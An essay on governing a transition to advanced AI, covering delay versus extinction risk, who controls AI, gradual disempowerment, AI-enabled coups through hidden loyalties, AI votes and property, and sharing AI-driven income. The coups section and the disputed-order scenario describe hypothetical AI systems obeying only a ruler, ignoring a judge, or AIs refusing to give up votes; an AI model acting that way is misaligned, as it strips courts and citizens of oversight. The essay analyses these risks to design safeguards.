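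A rough calculation shows how much policy can depend on the weight given to future people. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points. If another 820 billion people who might live later count equally, a reduction of about 0.007 percentage points is enough. Two governments could therefore accept everything on MacAskill's lists and agree about how dangerous AI is, yet choose opposite policies because they weigh future people differently.

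The numerical definition is more helpful because it covers a society's whole history. If that history could last for millions of years, a one-year delay hardly changes its value, while extinction would end the history itself. But this reasoning holds only for people who think lives in the distant future matter about as much as present ones, and MacAskill wants the concept to be useful to people with many moral views. Bostrom and colleagues point out that anyone who cares mostly about their own or their family's survival may want superintelligence to arrive in time to extend those lives. Such a person might think a thirty-year delay rules out a near-best future.

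In the interview, MacAskill ranked avoiding a permanently bad future above getting the benefits quickly. His earlier proposals, published as *Better Futures* (MacAskill), include slowing the intelligence explosion. Even so, he said the pause campaigns he had seen were counterproductive. He considers limiting the chip supply more promising than banning training, but worries that factories and power stations would stand ready for a sudden surge and that laggards would catch up.

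MacAskill would rather begin with less demanding measures that seem more likely to happen, such as a US requirement that each leading company publish a constitution for its AI and provide strong evidence that the AI follows it. He also supports tracking how much computing power exists, so that the United States and China could stop quickly if they discovered that the next step was too dangerous. Like the monitoring programme in the earlier example of three futures, this would be useful under many forecasts. His support for these measures depends on both his order of priority and his judgments about what a pause would do and which laws are likely to pass. Someone with the same priorities but different judgments could support the Sanders–Casar bill.

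Tristan Katz, another commenter, objects that if the transition is as dangerous as MacAskill believes, the priority should be to delay it, and any attractive vision of the result should carry a warning that people ought to try to avoid that result for now. Jonas Hallgren replied that this depends on whether a delay is possible, and that people find it easier to work towards something than only to avoid something. Both could be right, because most of what MacAskill lists would be worth having even if nobody built superintelligence for a century, so a campaign for delay could use it too.

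### When safety itself can't be undone

Viatopia requires both a very low risk of catastrophe and a wide range of open futures, but achieving the first may require giving up much of the second. Suppose superintelligence makes it cheap to build a weapon that could kill everyone. Bostrom and colleagues think preventing its use might take intensive global surveillance, strict limits on scientific knowledge, or a *singleton*, which is a single authority at the top of the world order that can defeat any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could also defeat anyone who later wanted to replace it. Humanity would be safe enough to reflect on its future, but might have lost the power to act on its conclusions.

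Refusing to choose can also have irreversible results. If governments do nothing, companies may build a system that nobody can switch off. Delay is irreversible too for the people who die while they wait. "Keep options open" is therefore poor advice unless somebody specifies which options, and for whom.

The best reply is that irreversible choices differ in how much they leave open. Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, where people who disagree about laws agree on a way of making them. MacAskill accepted the comparison and distinguished locking in a procedure that allows debate and change, as the American founders did, from locking in the rule of one person or family. Both bind later generations, but only the first gives them a way to correct mistakes.

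The American example also shows how easily a procedure can protect an outcome. The constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it barred any amendment to that clause until then. It still bars any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Anyone designing a viatopia would have to watch for such clauses, because the groups whose agreement is needed will ask for them.

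Governments could also set a date on which an emergency arrangement ends. *Better Futures* proposes "explicitly temporary commitments". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to continue it. In 1995, with 25 years of evidence, they extended it indefinitely. But time limits can also be abandoned. For centuries, Roman dictators gave up their emergency powers within six months, but Sulla later took the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

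A temporary authority is less attractive the more likely it is to refuse to give up power. Suppose that without any authority, humanity has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and otherwise reaches a good future. A permanent authority cuts the risk of catastrophe to 2 per cent, but has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove. The chance of a good future falls from 80 per cent to about 69. A temporary authority also cuts the risk to 2 per cent while it lasts, and a 5 per cent risk remains after it ends. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it keeps power and becomes a tyranny, the chance of a good future is about 84 per cent, the best of the three. If the chance that it keeps power is above about 14 per cent, humanity would do better without any authority.

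Nobody can estimate such figures accurately, but the comparison shows that before supporting an emergency authority, a government would have to describe what the authority could do, when its powers would end, and who could remove it if it stayed past that point. An expiry date in a treaty won't be enough if the authority controls the most capable AI and every other government depends on it.

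## What must an account of a good future say about who governs?

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" based on this principle (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A dictator who commanded every AI system on Earth would satisfy the principle, since it requires only that humans be in control.

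Burnham also proposed four guardrails at a parliamentary hearing, whose transcript Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He said people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Burnham called this the start of a conversation, so it would be unfair to expect a constitution, but whoever drafts the compact will have to decide which humans control AI, which decisions they control, what procedure they follow, and what happens when control fails.

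The principle that "AI does what we want" depends on who "we" are. When Burnham explained the guardrail on openness, he said he meant "Governments and the public", who often want different things. His office's statement adds that "elected governments" should shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, where voters can't replace the government. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a different view from President Trump, that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Companies also make decisions about control. On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer.

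Burnham wants control "at every level", which could mean that a person approves every action or only that people set the aims. A system that defends a network may act thousands of times a minute, so nobody could approve each action. But a person could decide every appeal against a refused disability benefit.

Burnham suggested placing the independent experts inside AI companies, but didn't specify who would appoint them or whether they could stop a company that ignored them. Byrne told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Even if the experts had a right to step in, doing so might not work. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate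 for much more capable systems.

### Why governments need their people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI plotting against them. States and companies serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and most people's consent, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over people's work, states and companies need people less and have less reason to serve them. These losses of influence can reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff can spend some of the savings on lobbying for rules that favour more automation, and a government that depends on that company for revenue is likely to agree.

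Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 70 of which depend on people's work. A general strike puts those 70 at risk, so the government has a financial reason to accept any demand that would cost it less, such as honest elections at a cost of 20. If machines take over most of the work and only 5 units still depend on people, a strike puts only 5 at risk, and the government no longer has that reason to hold honest elections. Rulers also act from conviction, habit and fear of revolt, so this example overstates how much revenue matters. But AI could also weaken the fear of revolt if machines do the work of the police and army.

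Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing wages. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that depended more on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and it has remained one. So existing good institutions may survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, though even Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army.

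Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks Kulveit and colleagues have shown how most people might lose power, but not how everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people who own capital will still have an income when wages disappear, and can have AI invest for them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and are few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, despite AI reliably doing what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its developers intend.

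One possible reply is that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. The example also supports Davidson, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which nobody could have mistaken for gradual change. I doubt the heads of the largest AI companies would fail to notice something similar.

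For most people, though, Davidson's version is hardly better. A few owners and officials would control AI, so humans would still be in control in the sense of Burnham's principle. Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. If an AI is more competent than people and aims to benefit them, he thinks refusing to hand decisions over could be a grave mistake. So a useful account has to specify which decisions people should keep even when AI would make them better. These might include who sits in parliament, but probably not how to balance the electricity grid.

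In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI, and that may come before the AI does. He objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's job and welfare protections, for example, might absorb shocks that cause conflict elsewhere.

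Resistance is likely, but its success depends on leverage. The writers could stop production because studios needed scripts. If a studio could make the same films without writers, a strike would not stop production. This weakens another of Davidson's arguments, that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears. The people with the most reason to respond would be losing their means of doing so. They would do better to obtain legal rights while they still have leverage over employers and governments.

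Giving everyone a loyal AI assistant would help only somewhat. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* gives the example of a world where people have 60 per cent of the influence, and companies and states have 20 per cent each. If assistants doubled people's influence while AI quadrupled that of companies and states, people's share would fall to about 43 per cent, even though each person could do more than before.

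### Coups that need fewer people

Power could also change hands quickly. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize a country without the cooperation of many others. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson explains that ordinary coups gain credibility when nobody is seen to oppose them. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, and visible resistance can destroy that impression. In Moscow in August 1991, crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, troops did not storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days.

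Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only him. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the armed forces later buy. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that plans and hacks far better than anyone else's.

Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If AI does most of the officers' work and the plotters need only three of them, the chance that all three obey is about 73 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. This makes having fewer officers who could refuse more serious, since one open refusal can encourage others.

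There are good objections to the claim that AI would make coups easier. A group has no exclusive advantage if its rivals have comparable AI, and most armies still consist mainly of people, whom software can't simply replace. AI could also make coups harder, because a system that reliably refused unlawful orders wouldn't give in to bribes or threats as a soldier might. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions. The danger therefore depends heavily on whose orders the AI follows and which ones it refuses.

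This creates a problem for Burnham's fourth guardrail. He told the committee that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". Doing so would keep hacking tools from criminals, but it could also give a few approved users the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. A compromise would keep the most dangerous abilities from the general public while giving courts, legislatures and opposition parties systems as good as the government's.

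### One authority, several states or many communities?

People who want to prevent both kinds of takeover disagree about how to organise power. Three common proposals each have an attractive best case.

| Arrangement | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A single central authority | It ends the race to build dangerous AI and protects everyone under the same rules | Nobody outside it can correct it |
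| A coalition of states | Members check one another and build on existing law | Members can block action, leave, or combine against outsiders |
| Many communities with a right to leave | People with incompatible values can live as they choose, and bad communities lose members | Somebody has to guarantee the right to leave |

The case for a central authority is strongest if one careless laboratory could kill everyone, because then no country could safely be left outside the rules. The case for a coalition is that governments make mistakes. Suppose each of five states has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous order to a shared AI system. If one state decides for all five, the risk is 10 per cent. If three of the five have to agree, it falls to about 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five to agree reduces it to 0.001 per cent. But if each state also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly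 rejecting a necessary order, requiring unanimity would block 41 per cent of necessary orders.

These figures assume that the states make their mistakes independently. Five governments that all take advice from the same AI model may make the same mistake together, so a coalition needs separate sources of advice as well as separate votes. It also needs the right members. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so a Manchester Compact that he would sign might contain very little. A compact without the United States would leave out the country where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

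Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of the third arrangement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People would form whatever communities they liked, strict or permissive, and anyone could leave. They would not have to agree on how everyone should live. A religious farming community and a city full of AI companions could exist side by side and learn from each other's failures. But a community that is losing members has a reason to stop people from leaving. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after more than 2.5 million people had left.

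### Who protects the right to leave?

If each community is responsible for enforcing its members' right to leave, the worst communities won't enforce it. An outside enforcer has to be strong enough to enter any community, including one with its own advanced AI, and bring people out. That enforcer is a central authority, although one with a narrow purpose, and people can't leave its reach.

Letting communities move beyond the enforcer's reach doesn't solve this, because a community could then forbid its members, or their children, to leave. Defenders of exit rights therefore have to choose between every person's right to leave any community and every community's right to leave the enforcer. The more attractive choice is probably to protect individuals and limit the enforcer. For instance, it could be allowed to inspect communities and provide transport but not to tax them or make other laws,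 and several bodies could share control of its forces. Somebody would still have to be able to stop the enforcer if it broke those limits.

People who leave also need somewhere to go. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country, but no general right to settle in another. They also need the means to start again. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony had no claim to a share of its property, although they had worked there for years. The colony held everything in common, in keeping with its members' beliefs. Members who know they would leave with nothing may stay for that reason alone.

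A rule that gave leavers a share would change how the colony lives, so it is hard to protect the freedom to leave without imposing any values. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of *domination* helps to decide what an enforcer may impose. Someone is dominated when another person can interfere in their life at will, even if that person is kind. On this view, an enforcer may stop a community from confiscating passports or cutting off communication, because these give its leaders unchecked power over members. The enforcer is not allowed to make the community worship differently or use more technology.

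Children are the hardest case for exit rights. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Susan Moller Okin later argued that a right to leave means little to girls raised without the education or confidence to use it. AI could intensify the dispute, since a tutor that talks to a child every day might teach that leaving is unthinkable. An enforcer that required lessons about other ways of life would be imposing the value that people should choose their own lives. Without some such requirement, though, children might grow up unable to use their right to leave. Anyone who proposes exit rights should admit that they include this liberal value.

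### Who counts as a member?

All three arrangements need a list of members, which is hard to draw up when a company can copy an AI program. Suppose a country has 50 million human voters and a constitution that gives a vote to every "person" but doesn't specify whether an AI can be one. If a court decides that it can, a company that runs 60 million copies of one system could outvote all the human voters. If the court counts all the copies as one voter, they would have almost no influence.

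Giving each AI a smaller vote doesn't solve the problem. At a tenth of a vote each, 300 million AIs would have 37.5 per cent of the total, enough to block any amendment that needs two-thirds. If the company then doubled the number, they would have a majority of about 55 per cent. A fixed share for all AIs together would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the share and decide how the AIs divide it. "Majority", "two-thirds" and "unanimous" have no definite meaning until it is settled in the constitution who counts as a voter.

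Legislators have begun to consider whether AI can be a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", mainly to settle who pays for damage they cause. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its public bodies to treat AI as a legal person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that even without a law on AI personhood, American company law may already let a program control a company, which can own property and sue.

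Whether AIs may own property is a separate question from whether they may vote, since companies can own property but can't vote. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AIs able to own property and make contracts would have more to gain from cooperating with people and more to lose from fighting them. But AIs could use their wealth to buy influence. Part of Davidson's answer is that they might not have much wealth to use. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to running costs. Governments could also tax AI earnings heavily, provided they still want to and AIs have not gained control of the legislature.

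An AI could have representation without either right. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two people, one chosen by the Crown and one by Māori groups connected to the river, speak for it. Guardians could similarly object if a company treated an AI cruelly. This would be a sensible precaution while nobody knows whether AIs can suffer, because if they can, a society that gives them no protection might mistreat more minds than it has citizens. Votes for AIs that can't suffer would simply be extra votes for whoever trains them. Protecting AIs from cruelty seems much less risky than letting them vote, because human voters can repeal a mistaken protection, whereas AIs with a majority could refuse to give up their votes.

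### One disputed order

Suppose a country has a public AI that runs the electricity grid, defends government networks and can block internet traffic. Ten days before an election, a cyberattack shuts down the benefits office. The interior minister blames a protest movement and orders the AI to block the movement's websites and messages for 14 days. The movement denies involvement.

The law allows an emergency block of up to 72 hours if an official whom the minister can't dismiss also signs the order. If the AI obeys the minister regardless, this limit has no effect until somebody reaches a court, perhaps after the election. If the AI follows its own idea of justice, the country has lost control of it. Its designers could instead make it reject orders that are clearly outside the law and send doubtful ones to a judge. An AI designed this way rejects the 14-day order. The minister then obtains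 the second signature for a 72-hour block, which is valid if the movement really is responsible.

The movement appeals. An ordinary case would take a month, so the law has to provide an emergency judge who can rule within six hours, and settle whether the block applies in the meantime. If six more hours of attacks would do 30 units of harm, and silencing an innocent movement for six hours would do 10, blocking at once is better only if the movement is more than 25 per cent likely to be guilty. The evidence of guilt comes from the public AI's own analysis of the attack, so the judge needs experts, and preferably another AI from a different developer, to check it. A right to leave the country would do little for people who want to vote there next week, but under a coalition of states the movement might also appeal to an international court.

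The judge finds the evidence too weak and cancels the block, but the minister tells the engineers to keep the block running. Both the minister and the judge are human, so the principle that humans must keep control doesn't settle whom the AI should obey. The law has to put the judge's cancellation above the minister's order, and the engineers have to build the AI accordingly. The law could also let any three of five keyholders, including an opposition politician and an election official, switch off the blocking function.

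If the AI itself ignores the judge, people have to shut it down. But the same system runs the grid, so shutting it down could leave hospitals without power. The government can avoid this only if it has separated the two functions beforehand and trained staff to run the grid by hand. If the law gives AIs standing, the system's guardian might also appeal against the shutdown, and the court would need a rule on whether the system stays on during the appeal. The movement also needs a remedy for the hours it lost, such as extra broadcasting time. Postponing the election might be fairer, but the minister shouldn't make that decision.

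The minister's party wins anyway and proposes to allow 30-day blocks without a judge. If an ordinary majority can make that change, the protections last only until a government wants to remove them. Sweden's parliament has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between, and a similar rule would give voters a chance to object. The government could still get round it by having the developer retrain the AI to accept weaker evidence of an emergency. The law would stay the same, but orders that the AI used to send to a judge would take effect at once. Retraining of that kind should need the same two votes, and the court should keep a copy of the old model so that it can compare how the two models treat the same orders.

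## What must an account of a good future say about ownership, work and social life?

The laws in that example would protect people's votes and websites, but not their incomes. When company leaders and politicians discuss incomes after AI, they often promise "abundance", meaning that machines will produce plenty for everyone. This promise doesn't specify who will own the output, and neither does the forecast that AI will multiply world output tenfold. If output doubles and the owners of data centres take the whole increase, nobody else is better off, and people who have lost their jobs are worse off.

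American workers already receive a shrinking share of a growing economy. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the first since 1929 that workers receive less than half of it. Their share was about 58 per cent in 1970 and began to fall long before modern AI, while union membership declined and trade became more global.

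### How much would everyone get?

The simplest way to share the rest is to tax it and pay everyone the same amount. If *Y* is national income, *s* is labour's share, *t* is the tax rate on income that doesn't go to labour, and *N* is the population, each person receives

*d* = *t*(1 − *s*)*Y* / *N*.

*Economy Is Running Hot on Strong Consumer Spending Growth* (Richter, 2026) puts US output in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of $33.0 trillion. Output and income should in theory be equal (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Gross Domestic Income*, 2026), so this figure can stand for *Y*. The Census Bureau estimates that the US had 341.8 million people in July 2025 (FOX 32 Chicago, *US population growth slowest since COVID-19 pandemic*, 2026). Non-labour income is then about $16.6 trillion, or $48,660 a person, and a 25 per cent tax on it would fund a payment of about $12,165 a year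 to every adult and child.

Now suppose that AI doubles output and cuts labour's share to 20 per cent, while the tax rate stays the same.

| Average per person | Today | Output doubled, labour's share 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from work | $47,888 | $38,619 |
| Equal payment at a 25% tax | $12,165 | $38,619 |
| Non-labour income after the tax | $36,495 | $115,857 |

Pay and the payment match in the second case only because a quarter of 80 per cent is 20 per cent. The payment more than triples, but average pay falls by 19 per cent even though output doubles. A tax of 6 per cent would make up for that fall on average. For pay and the payment together to keep up with output, the tax would have to be 37 per cent. Someone who promises abundance could have either rate in mind, or might not have thought of a rate at all.

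The losses would also be uneven. A cashier whose job disappears would lose their whole wage rather than the average 19 per cent, and at a 6 per cent tax would have to live on $9,269 a year. The government would also collect less income tax from wages and would need some of the new revenue to replace it.

A law using the formula would have to specify how officials measure *s*. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a higher figure, mainly because the agency covers only businesses and counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay. If Congress applied that figure to the whole economy, today's payment would be about $770 lower.

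### How much of it is profit?

In practice, a government could not tax all $16.6 trillion. DBnomics' *Table 1.11. Percentage Shares of Gross Domestic Income* (2025) lists the official components, including depreciation, which is the value of the buildings, machines and software that wear out or go out of date. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Consumption of Fixed Capital* (2026) puts depreciation at $5.2 trillion a year at the end of 2025. Companies have to spend about that much on replacements to keep producing the same amount. Another component is sales taxes and similar charges, which governments already collect.

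The remainder is the net operating surplus, which the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis put at $9.08 trillion for the third quarter of 2026. Besides company profits, it includes interest, the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, and the earnings of self-employed plumbers and doctors, much of which is pay for their work. The bureau's *Corporate business* (2026) put corporate profits before tax at $4.57 trillion for the second quarter. The quarters differ, but profits are only about half of the surplus, so the choice of which to tax matters a great deal.

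| What the government taxes at 25% | Size of the base | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| All non-labour income | $16.6 trillion | $12,165 |
| Net operating surplus | $9.08 trillion | $6,643 |
| Corporate profits before tax | $4.57 trillion | $3,339 |

Governments tax much of this income already, so only part of each payment would be new money.

AI could make depreciation more important. A company that spends $30 billion on chips that last five years must deduct $6 billion a year in depreciation before it makes any profit. Companies might also respond to a high tax by moving profits abroad or building fewer data centres, but the formula treats *Y* as fixed. Doubling the tax rate raises the payment only if taxable income falls by less than half.

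### What happens to wages?

The 20 per cent share in the example was an assumption. Economists have tried to predict how wages would change as machines took over more of people's work, and their answers depend on what they assume about the work that is left.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a company that automates its accounting still needs someone to repair its roof.

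A small example of the model is an economy with 100 workers and 300 machines, where each machine can do one worker's worth of any automated task and production needs every kind of task in equal amounts. If machines can do 60 per cent of tasks, the workers concentrate on the other 40 per cent, with 2.5 workers for each percentage point of human-only tasks and 5 machines for each point of automated ones. Workers are scarce, so wages are high. If machines can do 90 per cent of tasks and workers do only the rest, there are 10 workers for each point of human-only tasks and only 3.3 machines for each automated one. Some workers then have to compete with machines for automated tasks, and wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work.

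With 300 machines, this happens once they can do more than 75 per cent of tasks, well before full automation. But companies can build more machines. If they have more than 900 when machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, workers are scarce again and wages recover. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Once machines can do every task, building more of them no longer makes workers scarce.

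They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks are always too complex for machines, which take over a constant fraction in each period | Rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
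| Burst of automation | Machines soon do much cognitive work, but many harder tasks remain | Collapse, then recover as companies build more machines |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives growth rates for two of these scenarios. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year under business as usual and eventually by 18 per cent a year in the baseline AGI scenario. In this model, wages could collapse while output doubles about every four years.

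Other assumptions change these results. If production needs minerals or other inputs in fixed supply, growth stalls and wages do worse. If machines also take over research, the returns to every factor of production rise, including wages. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most workers lose out. Slowing automation could help workers considerably, but the country would give up a growing share of its possible output. Society might reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. If there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep growing even though machines could do everything.

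Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work, and asks what happens as it becomes very plentiful. Output comes to depend on the sum of computing power and human work, measured in the same units. If people contribute 1 unit and computers 9, labour's share of income is 10 per cent. If computers contribute 99 units instead, output is ten times larger, labour's share is 1 per cent, and the wage is unchanged. Employers will pay a person no more than the computing power needed to do the same job could earn elsewhere.

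In this model, workers as a group can still earn more than they would have without any computing power, because they could always keep producing what they produced before. But that is a low standard for today's workers, whose labour computers already make more valuable. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with machines that help them and lose that advantage when the machines begin to compete with them.

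Restrepo also expects some jobs to remain because nobody bothers to automate them. According to Fortune (2026), he suggests that computing power may go instead to "bottleneck" work on which future progress depends, such as reducing existential risks. A person might then keep a job for life because it matters little to growth.

Newer work suggests that wages can rise while labour's share of output falls. If workers receive 60 per cent of an output of 100 and later 50 per cent of an output of 150, their pay rises from 60 to 75. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) studied the United States and eleven other industrialised countries and concluded that labour's share in all twelve was above the level that would maximise wages. They estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Their proof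 assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Its results depend on σ, which measures how easily employers can replace workers with AI. Labour's share of income falls whenever σ is above 1, but wages fall only when σ is above 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of income. If α is a third, wages fall only when σ is above 3, which is higher than existing estimates.

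Both results fit the early stage of Korinek and Suh's model, in which automation makes workers more productive and wages rise. Estimates made while workers are still scarce can't show what would happen after that scarcity ends. A finance ministry should therefore not take rising wages as evidence that its tax system will survive. It should also watch labour's share of income and plan separately for the possibility that wages collapse.

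### Four ways to share the income

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) praises Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which allows a rigorous argument about its effects. But even in his model, where almost all income eventually goes to computing power, how a particular family fares depends on who owns the computers. People have proposed several ways to spread that income, and an account of a good future would need different details for each.

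| Proposal | Owner | What pays for it | When people benefit | People in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Private companies | A tax on a base that the law defines | As soon as the tax raises money | Excluded unless the law includes them |
| Shares in a public fund | The public, for part of each company | Dividends and sales of assets | Slowly, unless the fund starts large | Usually excluded, even if the fund owns foreign companies |
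| Universal basic resources | Each person, for a set amount or fraction | Computing time, energy or land | Once there is enough to hand out | Depends on who controls the resource |
| Tax or pledge on windfall profits | Private companies | Profits above a set level | Only if a company passes that level | A pledge can cover everyone |

Cash payments can start soonest, but a legislature can cut them quickly, and people whose labour nobody needs may have little leverage to prevent cuts. A public fund gives them an asset instead. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, though politicians still decide the amount, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

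Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a national version in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large companies would give a fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and every adult would receive a distribution. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 7 per cent of each company after three years and 22 per cent after ten. That pace may be fast enough for Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, but not for the one in which machines can do everything within five years.

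The law would also have to specify whether people could sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply because they needed cash right away, while managers and a few investors gained control. A ban on sales prevents this, but it also stops people from using their shares to buy a house or start a business.

*Universal basic resources* are things people can use directly, such as computing time, energy or land. Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or give away. The value of that slice depends on whether it is a fixed amount or a fixed fraction of the total. If computing power grows a hundredfold and its price falls by 99 per cent, a fixed number of hours loses 99 per cent of its value, while a fixed fraction becomes a hundred times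 as many hours, worth about as much as before. In either case, a family that needs a flat still depends on what other people will pay for its slice.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profit that is very large relative to world output. In their illustration, a company gives away nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of the portion between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of the portion between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion and a company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion, it owes about $251 billion, or roughly $31 for each person on Earth.

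Such a company would earn more than half as much as all American corporations combined do now. If fifty companies shared the same profit equally, each would earn $48 billion, well below the level at which payments start, so none would owe anything. The pledge therefore works best if one company earns nearly all the profit. A competitive market would need a different rule, although competition might also help people by lowering prices.

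People in other countries are easy to forget because only the choice of *N* determines whether the formula includes them. In the example with doubled output, a 25 per cent tax raises $13.2 trillion. If *N* is the population of the United States, each American gets $38,619, but if *N* is the population of the world, everyone gets about $1,610. Though small by American standards, that is more than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, even before allowing for lower prices in poor countries. It would make a noticeable difference to the girl in the Azerbaijani village whom Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe. An American plan could also give 5 per cent of the money to other countries and keep the rest. A plan that only promises to share AI's benefits "with everyone" doesn't specify which of these divisions it means.

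*N* also needs a definition within a country, since it might include recent immigrants, prisoners or citizens who live abroad. If the law ever lets AI systems own property, lawmakers will also have to decide whether those systems' income counts towards the tax base.

### What stays scarce

No increase in output could give everyone the best house on the lake, a seat in the front row, a place at the most selective university or first prize in a competition. The economist Fred Hirsch called these *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) because their value depends on how a person's share compares with other people's. He compared the pursuit of them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

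Suppose a lake has ten houses on its shore and 1,000 households would like to live there. Robots can build more houses, but they can't add shoreline to put them on. If everyone's income triples, the households bid against one another until the houses cost about three times as much, and the same ten households buy them. If some incomes rise more than others, the households that gain least fall further behind. In the earlier example, an average worker who gets both wages and the equal payment has 29 per cent more after output doubles, while the owners of capital have more than three times as much. The worker can buy more food, clothes and entertainment, but is less likely to get a house on the lake.

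An account of a good future therefore needs a rule for allocating such goods as well as a rule for income. An auction would give the houses to the richest households, while a lottery would assign them at random. If households took turns, each could use a house for about a week every two years. A society could choose any of these rules, however rich it was.

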